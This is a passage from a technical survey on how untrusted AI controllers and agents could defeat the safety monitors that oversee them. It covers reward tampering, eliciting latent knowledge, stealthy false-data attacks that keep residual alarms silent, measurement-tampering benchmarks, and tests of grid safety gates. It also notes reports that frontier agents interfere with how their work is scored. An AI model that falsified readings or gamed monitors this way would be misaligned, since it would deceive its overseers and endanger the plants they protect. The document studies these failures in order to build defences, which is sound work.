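Influencing a quantity can be an instrumental goal only if the quantity lies on a chain from a decision to the reward, as the gauge readings do here. But an arrow in the diagram means only that one quantity may depend on another. If the fallback earned as much as the controller, there would be no incentive, yet the diagram could look the same. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the diagrams only to rule incentives out. Showing that an incentive is present requires numbers, such as the 36 points above.

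The calculation also doesn't show that training would produce the behaviour. If no training run combines the lighter liquid with a level near the trigger, the controller never receives the extra reward, so training can't reinforce the behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how often training produces it.

A trained controller also does not necessarily seek reward. Training uses reward to adjust the controller, and the result may be a set of habits that happened to earn reward during training. Following earlier work, Everitt and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which concerns whether the training process rewards the right thing, from inner alignment, which concerns what the learned system itself optimizes. They study only outer alignment, so they do not address this problem.

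The objection weakens any prediction of behaviour from reward alone. It is less reassuring to someone who needs a guarantee, because the controller in the example hides danger without pursuing any goal. It also barely applies to a controller that plans by using a model of the plant and the monitor to search over commands. If that model includes how density affects the gauges, the search can find the extra 36 points directly.

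### Agents that can alter what they observe

An earlier theory paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describes an agent that can falsify its own inputs. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent, and the agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. A reward-maximizing agent would make the box report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

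Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), on the generous assumption that the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. Comparing the two gives

$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

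The agent therefore uses the box by the time *P* passes this threshold. The threshold is about 74 percent when the average reward is 0.64 per step, as in the tank with accurate readings.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent whose goal is defined by its observations. It would fake those observations if that were quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that scores points for correct predictions would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because the box cuts it off from new information. They offer these results as arguments, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that they are not complete proofs. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) illustrates the reward case with a grid containing one special tile, where an agent can alter its sensors so that every reward reads as roughly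 10¹⁶.

Everitt and colleagues have a more concrete version, in which an agent earns reward for diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area. One tile sticks a small picture of a diamond onto the lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering its view with pictures and then walking to the goal area.

In all these cases, false readings corrupt the reward itself. The tank is different because the controller would have an incentive to falsify readings even if its owners measured throughput perfectly. The reward would be accurate, and the false readings would affect only how long the controller stayed in control to earn it.

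Everitt and colleagues also point out that when the agent and the reward function share the same observations, tampering can deprive the agent of information it may need. A controller with its own sensors can blind the monitor without losing that information. Even if it shares the monitor's gauges, it may be able to correct for an error it caused.

### Using what the controller's model contains

When the readings fit both a safe and an unsafe state, the controller's model may still contain information that distinguishes them. A model that accurately predicts the gauge readings for each supply is likely to represent the liquid's density in some form. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how people could gain access to such information. Their motivating example is an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after a series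 of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever happens. The prediction model may contain the information that the footage is false, even though no camera shows it.

An obvious approach is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions from the prediction model's internal state. People provide the training answers by looking at the camera footage. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares two reporters using the example of a diamond on a pedestal. A direct translator answers according to what the model predicts will happen to the diamond. A human simulator answers as a person watching the footage would. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. The people providing the training answers would also answer that it is there, so the training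 data cannot favour the direct translator.

This is the same problem as the two-gauge tank, with reporters in place of states. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI system's model of the world and a human's. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator distinguishes situations that look alike on camera, but a reporter can also earn that reward by randomizing its answers. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* illustrates the limits of extra sensors by imagining tiny machines that replace everything in a room with replicas good enough to pass almost any test.

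The post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* makes a more modest proposal, which does without a reporter and uses held-back sensor data only to check whether the prediction model expects tampering. A comment on the post objects that such a check works only once. If engineers use the result to revise the system, they start optimizing it to pass the check, which may then stop detecting tampering. For example, a float that engineers keep out of the tank's control system is good evidence when they first compare it with the pressure gauges, but after ten rounds of retraining until the two agree, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

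Even a reliable reporter would not give the monitor a trusted channel if the controller could alter the model from which the reporter reads.

### When an agent with the right goal hides readings

In the tank, the controller's reward differs from what the owners want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant may have to hide observations from the human even if its goal is exactly the same as the human's. In these games, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, and each observes only part of the situation. An action interferes with observations if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human more information.

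In one example, a human chooses from a list of up to ten software versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system but can communicate only by removing entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal destroys information by itself, but a human who knows the policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by each removal, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. Removing entries also becomes unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can send messages freely.

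Emmons and colleagues find two further reasons for an assistant to interfere with what a human sees. It may show her a false choice to learn her preferences, for example by making two similar computers look different. It may also withhold details to simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is useless and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A summary identifies only the better setting, while the full manual also gives its value. In their model of human error, a person chooses the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth its average of 4, and her average result is about 3.93. With the manual, she makes more mistakes when the setting is worth only 1, which lowers the average to about 3.86.

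In a simulated game with five products, hiding information lowered the reward when the assistant had no private observations. The more private observations it had, the more hiding information helped.

A controller could be in a similar position if it has learned that one of the tank's gauges sometimes sticks at 9 m. Suppressing the stuck reading would prevent a needless switch, but the monitor could not distinguish this from hiding a true level of 9 m. The human in these games can allow for the interference because she knows the assistant's policy. A Simplex monitor is designed without that knowledge, because the architecture exists to run unverified controllers. Free messages would not help either, because the result for messages assumes a shared goal. A controller's good intentions therefore don't justify giving it access to the monitor's inputs.

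### Breaking the chain from readings to reward

The incentive depends on every link in the chain from command to reward, so breaking any one link removes it. Engineers could train the controller without the monitor, in a simulator where control never switches, so that low readings would not increase its reward.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a related design in another version of their grid. The agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent passes a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that rewrite the function. An ordinary reward maximizer rewrites it so that both rocks and diamonds count. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks. If that agent instead plans as though it will keep acting on its present goal, it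 has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

A controller trained without the monitor likewise acts as though it would always stay in charge. The proof does not carry over directly, though, because it assumes that a change to the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, whereas a switch to the fallback changes the plant. The controller also learns nothing about where the trigger lies, so it may cause many interruptions. The monitor returns to the training loop if engineers later retrain the controller on operating data or choose between controllers by how long each stays in charge.

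Another remedy is to reward the controller during fallback so that it loses nothing by switching. If it earns 1 a step during fallback, both totals in the example are 100. But the fallback reward has to match what the controller would otherwise have earned. If it would earn only 0.8 a step in normal operation on a difficult day, it gains by forcing a switch to fallback. A controller that loses nothing in fallback also has no reason to avoid triggering it, so the owners lose throughput.

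Everitt and colleagues describe a design that could avoid setting this reward by guesswork. It uses the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had acted, so the agent's own behaviour can't change it. For the tank, this would mean calculating when the monitor would have switched under a reference controller and rewarding the real controller accordingly. This can require a lot of computation, and it needs a good model of what would have happened.

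Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, which addresses false readings used to compute the reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model. The approach would not help with the tank, where the controller benefits from false readings because they prevent a switch, even if its own beliefs are accurate.

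The remaining option is to isolate the readings from the controller's influence. This works whatever the controller seeks, so it doesn't depend on whether trained systems pursue reward. Everitt and colleagues prefer to change the objective because they don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. A monitor benefits from both approaches, since isolation protects against habits and goals that nobody predicted, and a better objective reduces the controller's incentive to find gaps in the isolation.

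### When the danger is real and the readings are true

Like Al-Eryani's truthful adversary, a controller that cannot falsify anything can still change real conditions. In his test of added load, the monitor switched correctly, but the fallback could not handle the load. More sensors would not have prevented that failure. A fallback stronger than the controller may not be enough either, because the added load came from outside both. An optimizing controller might add such load as a side effect of earning reward. In the tank, it could raise throughput by booking deliveries through a second pipe that the fallback cannot close. The gauges would show the true level and the monitor would switch at 8 m, but the level would keep rising after the inlet closed. To prevent this, engineers would have to let the fallback close the second pipe, or include booked deliveries in the plant's state when they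 calculate the recoverable set.

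## Experiments: systems that learn to produce false readings

The attacks described so far assume an adversary that knows the plant well, and in some cases the observer, the alarm and the safe set. A controller bought from another company might not come with this information. If it were hard to learn from data, keeping it secret would be a useful defence.

Three studies tested attackers that start without a model of the plant. In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2024) attacked a pendulum's safety filter. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) attacked a car's lane keeping and a truck's cruise control. Mattos and colleagues attacked an electric motor's controller. All the plants were simulated, though the truck simulation ran on real-time hardware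 with a real vehicle data bus.

| Study | What the attacker could alter | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Arnström and Teixeira | the only sensor reading | 100 seconds of readings, commands and the observer's predictions |
| Mairaj ud din and colleagues | one sensor reading | recorded readings from normal operation |
| Mattos and colleagues | the only reading and the only command | 45 samples, collected while it disturbed the commands |

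### Learning the observer instead of the plant

The pendulum has to stay within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of upright. A sensor measures its angle, an observer estimates its angular speed, and a safety filter corrects any command that would take the pendulum out of the safe set. Arnström and Teixeira's earlier attack calculated the false reading that inflates the apparent safety margin fastest. Here the attacker had to learn the components of that calculation.

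The attacker fitted a model that predicts the observer's output from the readings and commands. Its two variables need not be the angle and the speed. Any continuous, reversible relabelling of the states will do, because states well inside the safe set stay inside it under the new labels. The filter had worked throughout the recording, so every recorded state was safe, and the attacker used the smallest ellipse around those states as a rough map of the safe set. The alarm had also never gone off, so its limit had to be at least the largest recorded residual.

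In the run that Arnström and Teixeira report, the pendulum left the safe set while the state estimate stayed inside it. The residuals were no larger than the sensor noise, but they were visibly biased in one direction. The detector from the earlier paper is designed to catch this pattern, but Arnström and Teixeira did not run it here. They also give no success rate over repeated runs, so the experiment shows that the attack can work on a plant with two state variables, but not how reliably it works.

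The attacker had to learn the observer, which was easier than learning the plant itself because an observer is a program, usually built on a simplified linear model. Keeping the observer's design secret gives little protection if an adversary can read its inputs and outputs. An untrusted controller may already have that access, but it may not be able to replace the sensor reading, which the study assumes its attacker can do.

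### Learning from recordings of normal driving

Mairaj ud din and colleagues trained an attacker only on ordinary sensor data. One neural network learned to predict a sensor's next reading from its past readings and the other sensors. A second learned to move the reading as far from the true value as it could while staying within the predictor's normal range of error. A third compared the altered readings with real data and pushed the second network towards readings that looked genuine.

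The test car was a small electric vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. The attacker falsified the sensor for its sideways position, while the sensors for its heading and rate of turn stayed accurate. The car drifted up to 2.51 m sideways and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane corridor, which extended 0.9 m to each side. The researchers had set the residual alarm to give 1 percent false alarms in normal driving, and it sounded on 0.7 percent of steps during the attack.

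The position sensor is a good target because the other two sensors cannot replace it. In a standard steering model, a car's sideways position affects neither its heading nor its rate of turn, so sensors for those two can at best show how the position changes, not where the car is. The plant is therefore not 1-sparse observable, meaning that losing a single sensor can make it impossible to determine the full state.

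An error in the position also does not die out by itself. Mairaj ud din and colleagues calculate how a small constant bias builds up in a linear plant. Suppose the false readings shift the estimate by *c* at each step, and an existing error is multiplied by λ from one step to the next. After *k* steps the total is

$$c\sum_{m=1}^{k}\lambda^m \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{c\,\lambda}{1-\lambda}\ \text{ if } |\lambda|<1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,k\ \text{ if } \lambda=1$$

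The tank in the earlier drift example has λ = 1, so its error grew steadily. If its errors shrank by a tenth each minute, the same false readings could never shift the estimate by more than 0.18 m. With λ above 1, the error would grow fastest, but the false readings needed to hide it would soon look abnormal.

The attacker needed memory because each false reading has to account for the error that has already built up. A network that used no history set off the alarm on 66 percent of steps. A network with memory but no access to the other sensors went undetected, though the peak error it caused fell to 0.83 m.

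According to the abstract, the attack evaded five published intrusion detectors, but the detailed results support this for only two. Those two monitor only the falsified sensor and flagged 0.1 percent of the attack samples. The other three compare several sensors and flagged between 23 and 28 percent, with their thresholds set for 1 percent false alarms. In 100 samples, that is about 25 alarms where an operator would expect one, so anyone counting alarms over a short period would notice. Two of these three were trained on labelled examples of the same attack, but the third was not and still flagged 24 percent. Mairaj ud din and colleagues attribute the detections to the car's real drift, which affects the sensors that the attacker did not falsify.

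On the truck rig, the same method raised the speed to as much as 7.7 km/h above normal during a 1,000-second run, and the residual exceeded the alarm threshold on only 0.4 percent of steps. The researchers also trained the system on recordings from a real heavy truck. That test involved no running vehicle or detector, so it shows only that the method can imitate real sensor data.

None of the tests included a safety filter or a fallback, so they show that the method gets past residual alarms, not that it prevents a Simplex monitor from switching. But a monitor that relied on the same position estimate would have received the same false information. The method also assumes that conditions during the attack match those in the recordings, so a new load or an unfamiliar road might expose the attack.

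### How much data an attacker needs

A recording is informative only if the plant's state changes while it is being made. If the tank stands at 7 m for a week with the valve in one position, the data contain almost nothing about how the level responds to the valve. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (De Sá, Prado and colleagues, 2024), a review of such methods, lists three weaknesses of learning by observation alone: it is slow, it can fail when the plant is in a steady state, and the learned model goes out of date when the plant changes.

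Mattos and colleagues' attacker gets around this by adding small disturbances to the commands, and for most of the learning phase it also hides the plant's response. For a linear plant without noise, the number of samples it needs is

$$T = n + (m+1)L - 1$$

where *n* is the number of state variables, *m* the number of commands and *L* the length of the stretches of data from which it builds its predictions. The motor has two state variables and one command, and the stretches were 22 steps long, which gives 45 samples. After that, the attacker made the motor's output swing by 0.5 to either side of its normal value while the falsified reading stayed flat. The true output passed the alarm limit at every peak.

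The simulation was a best case for the attacker because it had no noise, and the attacker knew the alarm limit and had estimated the normal operating point beforehand. Mattos and colleagues prove that the first and last phases of the attack stay hidden, but they have only simulation results for the main learning phase. They also note that the unusually regular pattern of the disturbances could reveal the attack.

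The alarm in this study checked only whether the reading stayed within a fixed band and ignored the commands. A Simplex monitor has a record of the commands, which would expose the flat reading. But an untrusted controller can collect informative data more easily than this intruder, because it varies the commands in normal operation and doesn't need to inject disturbances or hide their effects while it learns.

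### When an imperfect model gives the attack away

A model learned from noisy data is always slightly wrong. Al-Eryani tested the attack on the six-cell network using 400 models with random errors of 1 percent, and these errors exposed the attack in 92 percent of trials. The median trace on channels the attacker didn't control was 0.061, and 80 percent of the traces fell between 0.022 and 0.120. The assumed noise level was 0.02.

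Secrecy may be a weaker defence than these figures suggest, because a learned model may be more accurate than they assume. For small errors, the trace should shrink roughly in proportion to the error. At an error of about a third of a percent, the median trace would equal the noise level, and the attack would show in only about half of cases. The model that Al-Eryani fitted to 400 samples had an error of about 0.14 percent. By the same scaling, an attacker using it would leave a median trace of about 0.009, and even the 0.120 at the upper end of the range would shrink to about 0.017, still below the noise.

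At one sample per control cycle, collecting 400 samples would take between four seconds and seven minutes in the kind of network he studies. The comparison is rough because the two error figures may not measure quite the same thing, and a network in steady operation would provide less informative data than a simulation designed for fitting a model. Still, the comparison suggests that model error protects a system mainly while the system is new to the attacker.

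Model error matters even less when the attacker can correct it. The pendulum attacker read the observer's prediction at every step and adjusted its own model to match. A monitor can use an attacker's mistakes only if it has some evidence that the attacker didn't write. The pendulum attacker had replaced the only reading, so no accurate channel remained, while Al-Eryani's attacker had to contend with six.

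### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes measurements look good without producing the outcome they are meant to show. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give the example of an AI system that runs a power plant and hacks the electricity meters instead of generating power. They built four text datasets for testing detectors, in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome.

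In the simplest collection, short computer programs move objects in and out of a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three checks then test for the diamond by its shine, its hardness and its name. A program might remove the diamond, leave a rock of the same hardness and rewrite the other two checks so that they always pass. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because every check passes even though the diamond is gone. They call it a real positive when every check passes and the diamond is still there.

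Each collection has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part, in which some are false. The detector may train on both, but without labels showing which positive measurements in the untrusted part are fake. This setup represents cases where people understand an AI system's simpler actions well enough to rule out tampering but can't follow its more complicated ones.

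| Collection | Outcome | Measurements | Best detectors compared with simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | the diamond is still there | three checks of the vault | much better |
| Generated stories | an AI in a story reaches its profit target | three checks by an auditor | better, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | a text meets a stated condition | three questions about an edited version | better, but well below the ceiling |
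| Function correctness | a program does what its description asks | five to ten test cases | no better |

The score is the probability that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. To set a ceiling for the score, the researchers used detectors trained with the true outcomes. On the stories, some simple baselines scored well below 0.5, which means they usually rated the fakes higher.

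Most of the detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements, then try to extract what the model represents about the true outcome. This is a small practical version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The researchers' most promising method learns from examples in which the measurements disagree, on the theory that failed tampering causes such disagreements. It then looks for similar signs of tampering in examples where all the measurements agree.

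The results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that the best detectors almost matched the ceiling on the first two collections, but they write in their results section that none came close. They also used the true outcomes to choose which methods to feature, which tends to make those methods look better than they would in a new setting. The language models had at most seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how well detectors built on current systems would work.

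In the last two collections, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence behind. The researchers are unsure whether their methods did worse there because of a real weakness or because the examples are unrealistic. One of the fake positives is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. These tests miss the error even though nobody interfered with them, much as a gauge may be accurate at the levels where engineers calibrated it and wrong elsewhere.

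A detector that learns from failed tampering has the same limitation as model error in Al-Eryani's network, because both depend on the adversary making mistakes. Roger and colleagues expect that a system trained to avoid signs of tampering would leave few failed attempts to learn from. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a separate system to tamper in a safer setting. Their approach also can't distinguish an AI system that tampers with measurements from one that defends them against somebody else, because both could leave signs of interference. That would be a problem for a plant with both an untrusted controller and outside intruders.

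### Attackers built to attack

In all these experiments, the researchers intended the tampering. The pendulum attacker maximizes the perceived safety margin, the vehicle attacker scores better in training for larger false readings, and the motor attacker follows a path that its designers chose. In the benchmarks, the researchers wrote the tampering themselves or prompted a language model to write it, and no system trained against the detectors. The experiments therefore measure what is feasible, not how often a controller trained for ordinary performance would learn to do the same. AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that frontier AI agents sometimes interfere with how their work is scored, which suggests that training can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it.

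In the vehicle study, Mairaj ud din and colleagues also trained a version closer to the unintended case. It was rewarded only for producing readings that looked normal, not for moving them away from the true value. The alarm did not go off, but the error peaked at 1.18 m, compared with about 0.2 m in normal driving. A component that replaces a sensor with plausible values can therefore cause harm even if it is not rewarded for causing it. But this component was trained only to produce sensor readings, so the result does not show that a controller would learn to produce false ones while learning to drive.

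A direct test would train two copies of a controller for ordinary performance under a Simplex monitor. For one copy, the monitor would rely on gauges that the controller could influence through normal operation, as in the tank where it chooses between liquids of different density. For the other, the monitor would use the simulator's true state. If the first copy reached unsafe states without a switch to the backup controller more often than the second, the difference would show how far training had exploited the monitor's estimate. The training runs would have to come near the trigger often enough for the behaviour to be rewarded; otherwise, a negative result would mean little. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Roger and colleagues propose training agents to avoid actions that a detector is likely to flag, which would test the detector under pressure but would again give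 the agent an incentive to evade it.

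## Experiments: an agent and its safety gate that share the same data

A controller that never learns to falsify anything can still get past a monitor if somebody else corrupts the data they both use. Suppose an AI agent runs the tank and proposes raising the inflow, which would add 1 m. A safety gate, a monitor that approves or refuses each proposed action, checks the proposal. Both use the same state estimate of 7 m, so the agent proposes the increase and the gate approves it because a level of 8 m is harmless. If the true level is 9.5 m, the tank overflows.

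Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where corrupted data or records lead the gate to approve an action that breaks a safety limit. The gate's approval adds no assurance because the gate repeats the agent's calculation with the same inputs. The corruption may come from an attack or an ordinary database mistake.

Several recent designs put such a gate between a language-model agent and a power grid. The gate runs each proposed command through a model of the grid, called a twin, and blocks the command if the twin predicts a violation. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested one with a random command generator in place of an agent. In 500 trials under attack, the generator produced 421 unsafe commands and the gate released none. But the test used the gate's own twin to decide which commands were unsafe, so, as Rafy points out, the result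 shows only that the software applies its own rule. When the true capacity of the power lines was 20 percent below the value in the twin, the gate accepted 30 percent of the unsafe commands.

### False data that the estimator can fit

Grid operators have long used residual alarms to catch bad readings. They usually estimate the state from a single snapshot, *y* = *Cx* + *v*, with more meters than state variables. The estimator picks the state that fits all the readings best and gives accurate meters more weight:

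$$\hat{x} = Ky, \qquad K = (C^{\mathsf T}WC)^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}W$$

*W* contains the weights, and the residual is *y* − *Cx̂*. Now suppose an adversary adds *Cd* to the readings, where *d* is any change of state. Since *KC* is the identity matrix, the new estimate is *x̂* + *d*, and the new residual is

$$(y + Cd) - C(\hat{x} + d) = y - C\hat{x}$$

The attack shifts the estimate by *d* without changing the residual. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) proved this result. No alarm based on the residual can detect such an attack, because the false readings are exactly those that a grid in the state *x* + *d* would produce.

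For example, suppose two lines carry 40 and 30 MW into a third, which carries 70 MW, and each has a meter. An adversary needs to control two of the three meters to change the readings to 30, 30 and 60 MW, which still add up. In general, with *m* meters and *n* state variables, controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough for some attack of this kind, and an adversary who chooses the meters well can need far fewer. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually give one state variable a chosen false value by altering ten meters.

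They also list obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know how the grid is currently connected, which changes often because of maintenance and faults. Many meters are in guarded substations. The proof uses a linear model, which is less accurate for large grids. The first obstacle may not hinder an agent inside the control room's software, since the agent may need to know how the grid is connected to do its job.

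An adversary who controls only some channels may be unable to fit the estimator's model exactly, but can come close if those channels are nearly critical. A channel is critical if the other channels can't determine the state without it. The estimate then fits that channel's reading exactly, whatever the reading is, so the channel's residual is always zero. Xia measures how close a channel is to being critical by the fraction of a change in its reading that shows up in its own residual, which is 1 − [*CK*]ᵢᵢ for channel *i*.

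When a solar installation misreports its power output in the grid that Xia simulated, its residual changes by a median of 1 percent of the error. Overstating output by 100 kW therefore changes the residual by only about 1 kW. Local distribution grids have few other sensors, and the estimator fills the gaps with demand forecasts that are typically off by 30 percent. The smallest possible effect on the alarm statistic grows with the square of the error in the estimate, so an adversary who needs only a small error can cause it while barely changing the statistic.

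### A simulated grid with a hidden true state

Xia's study, like Al-Eryani's, is a single-author preprint. It uses a standard test grid with 123 connection points, to which Xia added 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. The voltage rises when solar installations export more power, so the operator caps their exports to keep it within 5 percent of its nominal value. Each request is to relax the caps on two to five installations.

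The simulation keeps a true grid, which neither the agent nor the gate can access, and the operator's twin, which is built from records and receives its state from an estimator. A hidden evaluator applies each request to the true grid and checks whether the voltage would exceed the limit. The study covers 1,654 requests, chosen so that about half are unsafe. All the safe ones bring the voltage to within 1 percent of the limit, which makes the test much harder than routine operation.

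The adversary controls the data that all the solar installations send through their vendors' cloud services, but it can't alter the utility's own sensors or its customers' smart meters. It knows the twin and all the readings, and looks for false data that bring the predicted voltage under the limit with the least effect on the residual. In other cases there is no attack, but a record is wrong. For example, a distribution line has three separate conductors, called phases, and the records may assign an installation to the wrong one.

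The ordinary gate combines the twin's prediction with two residual alarms. The independent gate approves a request only if the ordinary gate does and two further checks succeed. The first starts from smart-meter readings instead of the estimate:

$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \le V_{\max}$$

Here *y*ⱼ is the measured voltage at point *j* and Δ*v̂*ⱼ is the rise that the twin predicts there. The gate applies this check at the four points with the largest predicted rise. In the tank, if a float reads 9.5 m and the request would add 1 m, the gate refuses, whatever the estimate is. The second check is a trial step, in which the gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change at the meters with the twin's prediction. The trial step mainly tests the twin, whereas a watermark tests the readings.

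| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack (%) | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase record (%) | Safe requests refused in normal operation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95 | 42 | 3 |
| Ordinary gate, 0.5 percent margin | 71 | 13 | 51 |
| Ordinary gate, 1 percent margin | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Solar data read again and compared with the estimate | 94 | 41 | 3 |
| Solar data read again and used in the direct check | 82 | 29 | 18 |
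| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58 | 40 | 4 |
| Smart meters used in the direct check | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Direct check and trial step (the independent gate) | 3 | 12 | 22 |

The ordinary gate would have refused 99 percent of the unsafe requests in this set without the attack, but it approved 95 percent of them under attack. The attack typically raised the main alarm statistic by 0.9, while setting off the alarm would have taken about 30. A wider margin doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary who knows the margin can aim just inside it.

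The independent gate approved 3.1 percent of the 147 unsafe requests, or about five (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 7.3 percent), and refused 22 percent of the safe ones. The refusals should be rarer in practice. The direct check alone refused 56 percent of the safe requests within a quarter of a percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those more than three quarters of a percent below it.

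### How the gate uses independent readings

Reading the solar data a second time barely helped, since the adversary can send the same false values again. Comparing the estimate with the smart meters, which nobody had falsified, helped only a little. Suppose a request would take the voltage to 1.053 times its nominal value, with the limit at 1.05. The adversary needs to lower the estimate by only about 0.3 percent, and smart meters are often wrong by that much, so a comparison can't distinguish the attack from ordinary meter error. The direct check refuses the request if any of the four points would exceed the limit, so it doesn't have to establish that the estimate is wrong.

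When the gate read meters at the points with the highest estimated voltage, rather than those with the largest predicted rise, its direct check approved 15 percent of unsafe requests instead of 3.2 percent. This happened because the adversary could lower the estimate at the dangerous point and so keep the gate from reading the meter there. The independent gate approved 19 percent of unsafe requests with one meter and 0.2 percent with sixteen. But with sixteen it also refused 37 percent of safe requests, because each extra meter adds another chance for a random error to block one.

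Xia compared checking the same four smart-meter readings directly with feeding them into the estimator, which already combines many sources. Both gates were tuned to refuse about 10 percent of safe requests. On cases held back from the tuning, the gate with the direct check approved 8.4 percent of unsafe requests, while the gate with the improved estimator approved 31.9 percent. Both refused between 15 and 18 percent of safe requests on these cases, more than intended. The estimator weights each reading by its expected accuracy, which was about the same for the solar data as for the smart meters. Adding the smart-meter readings therefore removed only about a sixth of the false voltage shift at the points they measured.

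When Xia told the estimator to treat the solar data as 16 times less accurate, it did almost as well as the direct check. It approved 10.4 percent of unsafe requests, and the difference from the direct check could be due to chance. Xia objects that this requires the operator to name the suspect channel in advance, but the direct check requires a similar judgement, because it trusts the smart meters. Either method works if the operator knows which readings to trust over others. The direct check is simpler to audit and about a thousand times faster. The estimator with down-weighted solar data did better when the adversary controlled only the data from the installations making the request, because it could still use accurate data from the others.

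Four smart meters fall far short of the confinement threshold because they can't determine the state of the whole grid. The gate can still work with them because it needs the voltage only where the requested action could push the voltage over the limit.

The smart meters are less independent when the records are wrong, because the gate uses the same records as the twin to identify which phase each meter measures. One wrong label can therefore cause errors in both. The direct check still approved 28 percent of unsafe requests in these cases. The trial step lowered this to 12 percent because it can reveal that the grid doesn't respond as the twin predicts. Most of the misses came after a quarter step, which often changed the voltage too little to stand out from meter noise. The ordinary gate's alarms caught gross errors, such as a wrong switch position, but the gate then refused every safe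 request until someone corrected the records.

### Attacks adapted to the gate

The false data in these tests targeted the ordinary gate. Xia next let the adversary choose a separate attack against each gate from 18 candidates per request. The adversary knew which meters the gate would read but not what the readings would be.

While developing these attacks, Xia found a weakness in how the twin predicted the rise in voltage. The twin added the requested increase to each installation's reported output and limited the sum to the installation's capacity. Suppose an installation can produce 100 kW, the operator has capped it at 20 kW, and a request would raise the cap to 80 kW. If the installation falsely reports an output of 70 kW, the twin predicts an increase of only 30 kW, half the true increase of 60 kW.

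The trial step doesn't catch this. Half the request is 30 kW, which still fits under the 100 kW limit, so the predicted and actual changes agree. The prediction goes wrong only in the second half of the request, after the gate has finished testing. The independent gate approved 87 percent of 143 new unsafe requests, and both versions of the estimator with smart meters approved 98 percent.

The repair started the prediction from the cap that the operator had set, here 20 kW, instead of the reported output. It relies on the record of commands, as the tank's monitor did when it checked gauge readings against past valve settings. In normal operation, the repair changed the predictions by at most 0.004 percent. It would fail if an untrusted agent could edit the operator's record of the caps.

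After the repair, the adapted attack still got 20 percent of unsafe requests past the independent gate, compared with 78 percent for the estimator with smart meters and 36 percent for the version that down-weighted the solar data. The attack designed against the ordinary gate got 11 percent of these new requests past the independent gate, up from 3.1 percent in the first set. The adversary got the rest of the 20 percent through by exploiting abrupt changes in how the twin models the solar equipment's automatic voltage control, which let false data slightly shift the predicted rise. Xia had expected at least 90 percent of these attacks to shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2 percent, but only 71 percent did.

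Most of the remaining approvals led to small violations. Among requests that would exceed the limit by more than half a percent, the independent gate approved 1.7 percent. The 20 percent figure reflects only what this adversary achieved with 18 candidates, and a wider search might find a more successful attack. The first round of attacks had missed the weakness in the twin altogether.

### Trials with Claude agents

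Xia also tested whether language-model agents fail in the same way as the ordinary gate. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An outside adversary or a wrong record, not the agents, corrupted the data. The agents had to approve each request in full or in part, refuse it, or pass it to a human. They could run the estimator and the twin, read up to twelve smart meters, and carry out one trial step.

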